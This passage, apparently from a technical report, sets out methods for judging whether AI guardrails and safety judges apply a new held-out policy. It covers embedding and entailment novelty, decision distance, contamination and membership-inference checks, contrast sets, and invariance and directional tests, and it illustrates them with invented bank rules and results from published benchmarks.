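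| Decline requests for guidance on firearm fabrication | Do not explain how to build a gun | 0 of 6 | 0.32 | Same | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Do not open an account for anyone under 16 | Do not open an account for anyone under 18 | 7 of 8 | 0.02 | Narrower | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Do not favour one of the bank's own products over the rest | Do not recommend particular shares | 1 of 11 | 0.46 | Absent | 0.05 | 0.03 |

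The mean embedding distance is (0.32 + 0.02 + 0.46) / 3, or about 0.27, though none of the three rules is at that distance. A policy whose rules were all at 0.27 would have the same mean but would be a very different test. For a short policy, the evaluator can report the distance of every rule. For a long one, the median, the quartiles and the share of rules beyond a stated threshold summarize the distances fairly.

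The two-way entailment score is 0.94 for the firearm rule, 0.04 for the age rule and 0.03 for the product rule. This correctly marks the firearm rule as a rewording but barely distinguishes the other two. Scoring each direction separately does distinguish them, because the old age rule entails the new one but nothing in the reference set entails the product rule.

In this case the evaluator would stop counting the firearm rule as new. The age rule is worth keeping only if the test includes customers aged 16 and 17, since the old and new limits give the same result for everyone else. The decision distance between the two age rules depends entirely on how many of these customers there are. Only the product rule introduces a new subject.

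### Thresholds and human judgement

Whether a rule counts as new also depends on the threshold. Two of the bank's three rules count as new at 0.3, but only one does at 0.4. Published work shows the same sensitivity on a much larger scale.

Lu and colleagues built POLARIS, a system that turns written safety policies into test queries for chatbots. To find out whether the queries added anything to existing benchmarks, they embedded both and computed two scores at cosine-distance thresholds τ of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With b for a benchmark query, g for a generated query and 1[…] equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the scores are

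coverage = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[minⱼ d(bᵢ, gⱼ) ≤ τ]

novelty = 1 − Σⱼ vⱼ · 1[minᵢ d(gⱼ, bᵢ) ≤ τ]

Coverage is the weighted share of benchmark queries that have a generated query nearby. Novelty is the weighted share of generated queries that have no benchmark query nearby. The weights w and v each sum to 1. Each query's weight is proportional to its distance from its 15th nearest neighbour in its own set, so a query in a dense cluster of near-copies counts for less than an isolated one.

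| Threshold | HarmBench coverage | HarmBench novelty | SOSBench coverage | SOSBench novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45.2% | 96.0% | 8.9% | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 73.9% | 78.4% | 54.2% | 92.5% |
| 0.6 | 93.2% | 35.3% | 94.9% | 62.9% |

HarmBench is a general collection of harmful requests, and SOSBench covers scientific subjects such as chemistry and medicine. Depending on the threshold, someone could quote 96% to call the POLARIS queries novel relative to HarmBench, or 35% to call them derivative. Lu's team rightly reports all three thresholds. The number of neighbours used for the weights matters much less, since varying it from 1 to 30 changed the scores little for most benchmarks.

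These scores measure the novelty of the test queries, not the policies, so they can change even when the policies don't. When the researchers kept the policies the same but replaced the model that writes the queries, a version of Llama 3, with GPT-OSS-20B, novelty relative to HarmBench at the 0.6 threshold rose from 35.3% to 52.5%.

The formulas would still work with rules in place of queries. The weighting could be especially useful for a rulebook like DynaBench's, where one rule may appear in many paraphrases. The thresholds probably wouldn't transfer, because rules tend to be shorter than queries and share more stock phrases, and every embedding model spaces texts differently. An evaluator can set a threshold by using the same embedding model to measure the distance between rules and their paraphrases and the distance between rules on unrelated subjects.

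*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested which kind of novelty score agrees best with human ratings. The study examined AI agents that enter machine-learning competitions and revise their solutions over several attempts. Three trained annotators rated 300 attempts from 0 to 4 by how much the approach differed from the agent's earlier ones. The study then computed the rank correlation between these ratings and several automatic scores.

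| Automatic novelty score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge, given the annotators' rubric | 0.732 |
| Embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.637 |
| Embedding distance to the average of earlier attempts | 0.589 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.544 |
| Average embedding distance to all earlier attempts | 0.503 |

The GPT-5 judge matched human judgments best. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best embedding score, well ahead of average distance, which supports using the maximum similarity in the formula for d(r). The GPT-5 judge's lead over nearest-neighbour distance is somewhat uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. A weaker judge did worse than nearest-neighbour distance.

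Asking a strong model to compare every pair would be expensive with a large reference set. Bhushan and colleagues used embeddings to retrieve the nearest few of thousands of human solutions, then used GPT-5 to judge them, and the same method suits policies. They also summarised every solution with the same prompt before embedding it, so that matches wouldn't depend on coding style. Summarising policies this way could bring the embeddings of "firearm fabrication" and "build a gun" closer together, but a summary might drop an age limit, so the judge should see the original rules.

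All of this evidence concerns program code, not policies. The annotators also judged whether approaches were meaningfully different, which is closer to the crosswalk than to wording distance. The ranking is still a reasonable guide to which measures to try, and an evaluator could check it by having coders rate a sample of rule pairs from the policy.

### Pretraining data that anyone can search

Evaluators should report separate figures for pretraining and fine-tuning data. A combined reference set would contain much of the public web, and nearly every rule would lie close to something in it. The evaluator then couldn't tell when a rule is absent from the guardrail's fine-tuning data.

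When developers publish their pretraining data, as a few do, exact search is the natural first step. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents that were not in the training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the released data for passages of at least 40 words that also appeared in their candidate documents, and removed 156 candidates as a result. They acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

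A 40-word minimum suits a whole policy document, but few single rules are that long. To check a single rule, the evaluator should search for its most distinctive phrase, since they would learn almost nothing from a match for "do not share personal information". Indexes of n-grams make such searches practical even across trillions of words. These searches are worth doing because careful developers miss overlaps. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, verbatim in one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets, and the Olmo team has since corrected the error.

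To find reworded text at this scale, an evaluator can adapt a method from *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, by Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025). They define the novelty of a language model's output as the smallest cosine distance between that output and any text in the model's pretraining corpus. They worked with SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose pretraining data is public.

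The method has three stages. The researchers first cut the corpus into passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), embed them all, and retrieve the 100 passages closest to each output. They then cut the output into smaller chunks and use a slower, more precise model to find the highest similarity s between each chunk and the retrieved passages. Finally, they divide by the typical score of comparable human writing that is known to be absent from the corpus:

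calibrated score(q) = s(q) / median of s(h) for h in H

where q is a chunk of the output and H is the collection of human chunks of the same length and domain. A score of 1 means that the output is about as close to the corpus as new human writing is, and a higher score means that it is closer. For example, when asked what happens if you swallow gum, SmolLM2's base version answered that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version gave a longer warning about blockages and scored 0.51.

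Raw similarities need this calibration because they have no natural zero. Even human text from outside the corpus gets substantial scores, since language is repetitive and retrieval systems score short documents and information near the start of a passage higher. A raw similarity of, say, 0.7 between a held-out rule and the web could therefore be ordinary.

To adapt the method, an evaluator would replace the model's outputs with the rules of the held-out policy and fill H with rules from the same domain that were written after the corpus was complete. If these newer rules only restate old ones, the baseline will be familiar and the held-out policy will look more novel than it is. Davydov and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to the choice of H by swapping one set of human answers for another. Their main conclusions held, but two of the models changed places in the ranking.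 Length is also a problem, because their smallest chunks have 50 tokens and many rules are shorter.

One human labeller compared 149 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and agreed with the method about which answer was more novel 83% of the time. The initial work took roughly 8,000 hours of GPU time, nearly all of it for embedding the corpora. The researchers have released the resulting indexes, so later studies of the same models need little compute. But DynaGuard's experiments and GSPR both start from Qwen models, and Qwen3's training data is closed.

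### Pretraining data that nobody outside can search

With a closed corpus, the evaluator can only look for traces in the model. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on. The average log-likelihood of a document d with n tokens under a model M is

L_M(d) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p_M(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

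A membership-inference test uses this number, or a variant of it, to decide whether d was in the training data. But policies contain a lot of plain, predictable prose, which gets a high likelihood whether or not the model was trained on it. A better test subtracts the likelihood under a reference model that wasn't trained on d, giving L_target(d) − L_reference(d), so that the predictability of the text roughly cancels out.

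Banaei and colleagues tested how well this works in an unusually controlled experiment. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with the official data in the official order, but replaced about 0.1% of it with their own documents. They chose these by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The reference was the official model, which had not been trained on either document in any pair.

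The results are discouraging for testing a single policy. AUC is the probability that a document from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. For documents that the model had seen once, plain likelihood reached 0.519, and the best test without a reference model reached 0.566. Using the official model as a reference, which no evaluator of a closed model would have, raised the AUC to 0.767. Even then, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test identified only 3.8% of the seen ones, and a refined version identified 8.8%.

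The test caught more documents under some conditions, which policies may meet. With the same ideal reference, it caught about 41% of documents that had appeared four times and 79% of those that had appeared eight times, although each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. A widely copied set of terms of service may have appeared far more often. Short, formulaic texts were also easier to catch. When the researchers set a separate threshold for posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test caught 52% of them.

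Collections are also much easier to test than single documents. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set. Reaching the same chance took 87 pairs with OLMo's published checkpoint from before the final training stage. A company with a hundred published policy pages could try testing them as a group if it also had a hundred comparable pages that had certainly never been online and a suitable earlier version of the model, but few evaluators will have both. They also need the probabilities of individual tokens, which not every commercial service supplies.

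The experiment covers one small model and one stage of its training, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to larger systems. More importantly for policies, it also found that physics, mathematics and other papers from the arXiv repository became more likely under the retrained model even if they had never been in its training data, because it had trained on similar papers. That shift averaged 0.042 log-likelihood units per token, and including a paper in the training data added a further 0.023. An evaluator without matched unseen documents for comparison would have attributed the effect of related text to the document itself.

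That is a false alarm for copyright, but the effect of related text is close to what an evaluator of policy novelty wants to measure, since a model can be thoroughly familiar with a rule without having seen this version of it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes exact membership as a blurred target because unseen text can overlap heavily with training text, and a paraphrase of training text no longer matches the original. So a membership test that finds nothing shouldn't count as evidence that a policy is new. For most closed models, the accurate entry is "pretraining exposure unknown", and the policy-free baseline is a better use of the evaluator's time.

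### Where the wording misleads

In the bank's policy, the firearm rule is at a distance of 0.32 from its training match and the age rule is at 0.02, yet only the age rule changes any verdicts. These numbers are invented but meant to be realistic, and published tests of embeddings show why they are plausible.

Adding the single word "not" can reverse a rule but leave its embedding almost unchanged. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two unimportant words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. One of these sentences has a higher similarity, 0.98, to its own negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test in which a sentence should score as more similar to its paraphrase than to its negation.

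*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that this happens because the models learn to represent a word by the contexts in which it occurs, and "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" occur in much the same contexts. These three papers concern negation, not numbers, but 16 and 18 also occur in similar sentences, so a changed age limit will very likely have the same effect. N-gram overlap is no better at detecting such changes, as the seven shared word pairs out of eight show.

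The opposite error occurs when the same rule is worded differently. The fictional "ember" rule described earlier is a privacy rule, but it would lie far from every privacy rule in a normal reference set. Entailment and the crosswalk can catch both errors if the judge or coder has the definitions and notices the number.

An evaluator can test in an afternoon how badly a particular embedding model is affected. The evaluator writes a faithful paraphrase of each of 20 training rules, then makes a copy of each original with a limit changed or a "not" added. If the altered copies lie closer to the originals than the paraphrases do, no threshold on that model's distances will separate new rules from old ones. A developer could then also raise the reported novelty of a test set by replacing words in every rule with synonyms.

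## Telling a paraphrase from a change in the rule

To find out whether an edit changed a rule or only its wording, an evaluator can compare the verdicts that the two versions require. This takes more work than comparing text, because someone has to label items under both versions, but replacing words with synonyms can't inflate the measured novelty.

### Decision distance

Let y(x, P) be the correct verdict on item x under policy P. For two policies P and Q and a distribution D of test items, the decision distance is

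d(P, Q) = Pr[y(x, P) ≠ y(x, Q)], with x drawn from D

On a finite test set, this is the share of items that exactly one of the two policies forbids.

Now suppose that P is the held-out policy, Q is a policy from training, and a guardrail ignores P and applies Q without a single mistake. Its answer to every item is y(x, Q), which is also correct under P wherever the two policies agree. Its accuracy on the held-out policy is therefore

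Pr[y(x, Q) = y(x, P)] = 1 − d(P, Q)

If 40 of 1,000 items require different verdicts, d is 0.04 and the guardrail scores 96% without reading P. A second guardrail that reads P but errs on 5% of items scores 95% and ranks lower. Scoring only the 40 changed items reverses the ranking, since the first guardrail gets none of them right and the second should get about 38.

Accuracy on the changed items is therefore the figure to report. When a publication gives only an overall accuracy s, a reader who knows d can still work out a minimum. At best, the guardrail got every unchanged item right, so its accuracy a on the changed items satisfies

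a ≥ (s − (1 − d)) / d

When d is 0.04, a guardrail that scores 98% overall must have got at least half of the changed items right. If it scores 96% or less, it could have got all of them wrong.

A reference set usually contains many policies, and the relevant distance is from the held-out policy to the closest of them, since the guardrail may have learned that one. Even this distance can understate what recall can achieve, because a guardrail that combines rules from several training policies might match the held-out policy better than any single training policy does.

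*Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, gives an example of a measurable distance between two versions of a policy. Its benchmark consists of social media notes that 20 expert moderators labelled under a policy on "male-female opposition". The researchers then revised the policy's exception rules, which changed the correct labels of 10,000 notes (20% of the benchmark) while the notes stayed the same. A moderation system that applied the old policy perfectly would score 80% under the new one.

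### Four combinations of wording and verdict

Wording distance and decision distance can each be small or large, which gives four kinds of held-out rule. The rule pairs in this table are invented.

| Wording distance | Decision distance | Familiar rule | Held-out rule | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Do not open an account for anyone under 18 | Never open an account for anyone under 18 | Whether trivial edits disturb the guardrail |
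| Small | Large | Staff may quote a competitor's rates | Staff may not quote a competitor's rates | Whether the guardrail reads the rule closely enough to abandon the old verdict |
| Large | Small | Do not reveal where a customer lives to anyone who has not proved their identity | No steward may pass an ember to an unsworn guest | Whether the guardrail copes with new vocabulary, if the items prevent it from guessing |
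| Large | Large | Do not explain how to build a gun | Do not favour one of the bank's own products over the rest | Whether the guardrail can apply a rule that the familiar one does not cover |

The rule about competitors' rates gives the clearest evidence that a guardrail is using the policy it is given, because a guardrail that still applies the old version misclassifies every conversation in which staff quote a competitor's rate. But both versions cover the same subject, so success on this rule is only weak evidence that the guardrail could handle a new subject.

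The bank's product rule tests a new subject, at least relative to the gun rule. A high score shows that the guardrail did more than apply the gun rule, but the guardrail may have learned the idea in pretraining rather than from the policy text.

With the ember rule, a guardrail could use the shortcut described earlier and flag any home address without interpreting the rule. To prevent this, the evaluator would need to include some addresses the rule permits, such as one given to a caller who has proved their identity.

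### How the choice of items changes the distance

The labels "small" and "large" in the table depend on D. If D consists of banking conversations in which nobody mentions guns or compares products, the gun rule and the product rule both allow everything, so the distance between them is zero.

In the earlier example, a bank lowers its minimum age for an account from 18 to 16. If four of every 1,000 applicants are 16 or 17, the distance between the two rules on a random sample of applications is about 0.004, and a guardrail that still applies the old limit scores 99.6%. If the evaluator builds a second set in which half of the applicants are 16 or 17, the distance becomes 0.5 and the same guardrail scores 50%.

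A similar contrast appears in real data. ASSEBench collects records of AI agents at work, and each record in its safety subset has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, report that the two labels differ on only about 10% of the benchmark. They therefore drew a sample of 300 records in which the labels differ on exactly half. A judge that applied the strict standard perfectly would score about 90% against the lenient labels on the full collection and 50% on their sample.

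Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, explain why ordinary test sets miss boundaries like these. Training and test items usually come from the same collection process and have the same gaps, so a crude rule that works on one also works on the other. They propose that experts build contrast sets by making small edits to test items, usually changing the correct label. Across ten language datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, roughly a week of one person's work produced about 1,000 items.

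For a held-out policy, the evaluator would start from the clause that changed and write items on both sides of the old and new limits. In the bank example, these would be applications that are identical except for the applicant's age, which would be 15, 16, 17 or 18. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model's answers while writing such items, because that tailors the set to the model's mistakes. They also warn that contrast sets can only reveal failure. A guardrail that passes may still fail on a nearby case that nobody wrote.

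The evaluator should report results for both samples, since the random one shows how much the change matters in everyday use and the boundary one shows whether the guardrail applies it. If the report gives accuracy separately for changed and unchanged items, readers can estimate the overall score for any mix:

accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy on unchanged items + d × accuracy on changed items

The evaluator sets the value of d in a boundary sample by choosing the cases, so d shouldn't appear alone as a measure of the policy's novelty. Adding more 16-year-olds to the sample would raise it.

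### The floor set by labelling disagreement

Annotators make mistakes, and some of those mistakes look like differences between policies. Imagine that one group labels 1,000 items under a policy and another group labels the same items under a faithful paraphrase. The true decision distance is zero. If each group independently gets a share e of the items wrong, their labels will still differ on a share

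r = 2e(1 − e)

With an error rate of 3%, r is 5.8%, or 58 items in 1,000, so the 40 differing items in the earlier example could all be annotation errors.

When the policies really do differ, the measured distance m combines true changes with errors. For safe-or-unsafe labels, m = d(1 − r) + (1 − d)r, which rearranges to

d = (m − r) / (1 − 2r)

A measured distance of 10% would then correspond to a true distance of about 4.7%. If m is no higher than r, the labels provide no evidence that the policies differ. The correction is approximate because it assumes errors are equally likely on every item. Annotators probably make most of their errors near the boundary, which is also where the real changes are.

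To estimate r, the evaluator can have two groups label the same sample under the same policy. A clearer policy lowers r. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small model for labelling content, ran an AI labelling system on several phrasings of the same policy to find items whose labels changed. It treated these changes as signs of ambiguous wording or missing definitions and revised the policy text.

It also helps to derive the original and revised labels from a single reading of each item. In *Case as Judge*, the annotators recorded both whether a note broke the policy and whether an exemption applied to it. If an annotator misunderstands a note, the mistake is likely to affect both labels, so it won't count as a change, but a wrongly recorded exemption still will.

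The ASSEBench labels can't separate the two sources of disagreement. Weng and colleagues call a record "ambiguous" when its strict and lenient labels differ, but the annotators were following different standards. Some of those records may be clear cases that the strict standard forbids and the lenient one allows. A second strict label for each record would show how many are clear.

### Making controlled edits

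An evaluator can take one rule and edit it instead of searching for two policies that differ in a useful way. If each version changes only one thing, the evaluator knows what caused any change in the guardrail's verdicts. The table starts from the invented rule "Do not give a customer's address to anyone else".

| Edit | Result | Verdicts that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Never give anyone else a customer's address | None |
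| Reordering | The same rule, moved from first to last in the policy | None, unless the policy ranks its rules by position |
| Adding an exemption | …except to an ambulance crew in an emergency | Unsafe to safe |
| Narrowing the scope | Do not give a customer's home address to anyone else | Unsafe to safe |
| Widening the scope | Do not give a customer's address or phone number to anyone else | Safe to unsafe |

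The last column follows from which cases each version of the rule forbids. An exemption can only remove cases from the forbidden set, so no correct verdict can change from safe to unsafe. Any such change is therefore an error, even on unlabelled items. The evaluator still needs labels to find out which unsafe items should have become safe.

Someone also has to check that a rewording really is one. Weng and colleagues asked three annotators to compare each pair of policies on six points:

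- the strength of the obligation
- its scope
- its exceptions
- who bears the burden of proof
- the default verdict
- the level of risk that counts as a violation

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% of the intended paraphrases passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

Even a check this strict can miss a change in the rule. One of the paper's examples of an equivalent rewrite turns a ban on sharing private information "without verified authorization" into a ban on disclosing confidential data "without confirmed consent". A court can authorize a disclosure without the consent of the person concerned, and the two versions arguably require different verdicts on that case. Asking annotators to think of an item that would get different verdicts under the two versions would probably catch more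 of these problems than asking whether the texts match.

A rewrite meant to change a rule can also fail to change it. Weng and colleagues softened "must not" to "should avoid" in some rewrites and described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour in others. The annotators judged all six points unchanged in 30% of these pairs. A new number or a named exemption makes a better test edit, because people can agree on which verdicts it changes.

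### SingGuard's relabelled items

Developers can use the same kind of edit to train a guardrail. *SingGuard* starts with an item and a base rule, then edits the rule by changing its scope, adding exemptions, requiring different evidence or intent, or altering its priority. It then labels the same item again under the edited policy, which produces four possible transitions. For instance, suppose a rule bans pictures of weapons:

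- **Unsafe to safe:** A photo of a rifle becomes acceptable when the policy adds an exemption for licensed shops and the photo comes from one.
- **Unsafe to unsafe:** The same photo remains a violation if the new exemption covers only museums.
- **Safe to unsafe:** A photo of a kitchen knife becomes a violation when the rule expands to cover all blades.
- **Safe to safe:** The knife photo remains acceptable if the rule expands only to replica guns.

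Without the two transitions in which the label stays the same, a model could learn that an edited policy always reverses the verdict.

The accompanying benchmark has 500 test items for each transition. The researchers add or remove whole rules instead of editing clauses. An item that was unsafe under the default taxonomy stays unsafe if a new rule covers it, and becomes safe if the active policy contains only rules that don't apply to it. The results therefore measure whether a guardrail responds to which rules are present, more than whether it would apply a changed age limit or a new exemption.

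A guardrail that ignored the active policy and always gave the default label would score 50%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that accepts images and text, averaged 64.7%, and SingGuard's slow mode, which checks the rules one by one, averaged 74.2%. The accuracy figures can be converted into the share of items that each model flagged, counting any unreadable answer as an error:

| Default label | Does an active rule cover the item? | Correct verdict | Flagged by Qwen3-VL-8B | Flagged by SingGuard, slow mode |
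|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Yes | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Unsafe | No | Safe | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| Safe | Yes | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe | No | Safe | 5.6% | 8.4% |

On the unsafe-to-safe transition, Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better than SingGuard, with 73.8% correct against 72.2%. Comparing the first two rows shows that Qwen3-VL-8B also passed nearly half of the unsafe items that an active rule did cover, so its tendency to answer "safe" explains some of its success. A matching active rule raised its flag rate on these items by 26 points, compared with 48 points for SingGuard, which suggests that the trained guardrail responds more to the active rules. SingGuard still flagged more than a quarter of the items that no active rule forbade.

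The published results don't isolate the effect of the relabelling step. Average accuracy on this benchmark was 70.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.2% after reinforcement learning, but both stages used relabelled items along with much other data. Measuring how much the relabelled items contributed would require training a version without them.

### Invariance and directional tests

Software engineers have long tested programs by changing the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this idea to language models. Their invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline, and checks that the model's rating of the tweet's sentiment stays the same. Their directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect,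 such as adding "You are lame" to the tweet, and checks that the model doesn't rate the tweet as more positive.

Neither test needs labelled data, and both found faults in commercial products. In one company's sentiment model, changing a location altered the answer in 20.8% of cases, and adding a negative phrase made the sentiment score rise in 34.6%.

Ribeiro's team edited the content, but to test a policy-conditioned guardrail, the evaluator keeps the content the same and edits the policy. A paraphrase should not change the verdict (an invariance test), while a substantive edit should change it on the items the edit affects (a directional test). The evaluator needs both tests because a guardrail that ignores the policy passes every invariance test, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit passes every directional test on the affected items.

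Weng and colleagues tested both faithful rewrites and rule changes on language models that judge the records of AI agents. They first submitted each prompt three times unchanged, to measure how often a judge's verdict changes when the prompt stays the same. In the table, the middle three columns give the share of verdicts that changed after a faithful rewrite, minus this rerun rate. The last column gives the share that changed when a lenient policy replaced a strict one, without subtracting the rerun rate.

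| Judge | Changed on rerun | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

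GPT-5.4-mini looks less stable than Claude Haiku 4.5 before the rerun rate is subtracted, and more stable afterward. Between 6% and 10% of its verdicts changed after each kind of faithful rewrite, but most of those changes were random variation. For three of the other judges, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed between 6% and 9% of verdicts beyond the rerun rate, although the policy's content was the same.

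Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless edits as to meaningful ones, but their figures don't really support this. The strict-to-lenient switch changed at least 32% of verdicts, while no faithful rewrite changed more than about 10% beyond the rerun rate. The switch was also a very large edit that altered the default verdict for doubtful cases. A fairer test would compare moving an exception with adding a single exemption. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale judge in the study, showed no excess changes after faithful rewrites, so the problem may be smaller in stronger models.

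Of the 516 verdicts that changed across the five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as expected. But the lenient policy included an explicit instruction to lean towards safe in borderline cases, and a judge could follow that instruction while paying little attention to the rest of the policy. The directional test also doesn't measure whether the right verdicts changed. Each judge saw 200 items, and the share that changed ranged from 32% to 71%, so at least some judges must have changed too many or too few.

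For that reason, a directional test is much more informative when the changed items have labels. Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every item in the set right. For policies, the same test gives the guardrail each item under both the old rule and the new one, and awards a point only if both verdicts are correct. On items whose correct verdict changed, a guardrail that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice and scores zero, while one that guesses at random scores 25%. *PolicyShiftGuard* also trains on its pairs of blocking and permitting policies, with a penalty that pushes the model to give an image a higher unsafe score under the blocking policy.

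An invariance test without labels is similarly limited because it shows that a verdict changed, but not which verdict was right. Weng and colleagues describe an agent that correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge labeled the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, but safe after the exceptions were moved. The judge was unstable, but the rewrite seems to have led it to the right answer.

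*LPG* applied both kinds of test to guardrails that receive a list of rules. For the directional test, the researchers took conversations that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the list, so that the correct verdict became safe. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply supplied rules, did so in only 36%, apparently because it kept flagging many conversations that no remaining rule prohibited.

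The invariance test presented the same rules in a different order. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. The accuracy of the step-by-step version of Qwen3-4B barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.7%, but its verdicts on individual conversations were consistent only 89% of the time. Gains on some conversations cancelled losses on others, so comparing only the two accuracy figures would have hidden the instability. Some of that instability may be ordinary variation between runs, since the figures aren't corrected for it.

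A guardrail's result on one policy may not carry over to another. Among the main judges Weng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini responded least to faithful rewrites with the first base policy but most with the second. An evaluator should therefore run both tests on the held-out policy itself.

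## Testing whether the model uses the policy it is given

Wording distance and decision distance both require the training policies, which many developers keep private. Without them, the evaluator can still run the model on the same items, change the policy in the prompt and compare the verdicts. If a guardrail reaches the right verdicts on a held-out policy's items without seeing the policy, it must be relying on earlier training or on clues in the items.

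*SingGuard* warns that a guardrail may not follow the policy in its prompt. In one case from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, an image guardrail marked a firearm in a museum exhibit as unsafe, although the policy explicitly allowed historical and educational displays. The guardrail presumably relied on what it had learned about guns.

Four changes to the prompt help to show where the verdicts come from.

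| Change to the prompt | If the model uses the policy text | If it relies on what it already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the policy | Accuracy falls towards guessing | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Substitute the nearest training policy | Verdicts change where the two policies disagree | Verdicts stay the same |
| Remove only the violated rule | "Unsafe" becomes "safe" | "Unsafe" stays "unsafe" |
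| Shuffle the rules | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts stay the same |

Shuffling detects when a model that reads the list gives a rule more or less weight depending on its position, but it can't separate the two kinds of model.

### Omitting the policy

The score without the policy is the policy-free baseline. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, includes one for its own guardrail, BabelGuard-7B.

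| Items | F1 without the policy | F1 with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Seed queries | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Refined queries | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Responses | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The policy raises the guardrail's score on queries by only 2 points, to 0.97, and the researchers suggest that the guardrail has internalized general safety knowledge. The 0.97 alone would not show how little the policy contributed. On responses, the policy adds 12 points.

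The contribution also varies a lot between policies. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a human-written policy raised F1 by 3 to 37 points across four areas of content moderation. An evaluator with several held-out policies therefore needs a baseline for each, because an average could hide that the model needed only one of them.

*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tests five models on written regulations, using about 3,900 cases from 20 domains, including data protection law, finance and platform policies. Each case came with the correct rule, no rule, or a rule from another domain.

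| Accuracy | Correct rule | No rule | Rule from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

Of the four general-purpose models, only Llama-3.3-70B scored more than a point lower without the rule, and two scored slightly higher. These figures probably understate how much the models can use a rule, because the prompt cut each rule off at 300 characters and may have lost the part that mattered. Llama Guard is a special case because it is designed to use its own fixed list of harms. It answered "compliant" to nearly everything.

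A high baseline shows that the model didn't need the policy, but not why. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit by the same group, examined the source of these cases. The group removed the rule and the field that stated each case's outcome, then trained a simple classifier on the remaining words. Its AUC, here the probability that it ranks a violation above a compliant case, was 0.93. The descriptions evidently reveal many of the answers, so a model could do well without knowing any data protection law. An evaluator can train the same kind of classifier on the held-out policy's items, and should rewrite the items if the classifier succeeds.

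### A policy-free prompt that still asks a question

*LPG* (Latent Policy Guardrail) reports an omission test with a very different result. It tested Qwen3-4B, the same model in thinking mode (which writes out its reasoning before answering), and DynaGuard-8B, which had trained on business rules like those in the test. When the whole policy list was deleted, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. F1 had been between 27% and 57%, and it fell below 6% for all three.

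The models produced this result by answering "safe" almost every time once the policy was removed. That looks like heavy reliance on the policy, but "safe" is the right answer to "Does this conversation break any of the rules below?" when no rules are listed. The test left the task undefined, so it can't show whether the models already knew the rules.

A fairer prompt has the model use ordinary judgement. For the bank's chatbot, it might read: "This is a conversation between a bank's chatbot and a customer. You have no written policy. Using your general knowledge of how such a chatbot should behave, decide whether its reply is acceptable." The prompt should describe the setting in the same detail as the original but not hint at the policy. For example, adding "and treats the bank's products evenly" would reveal the policy.

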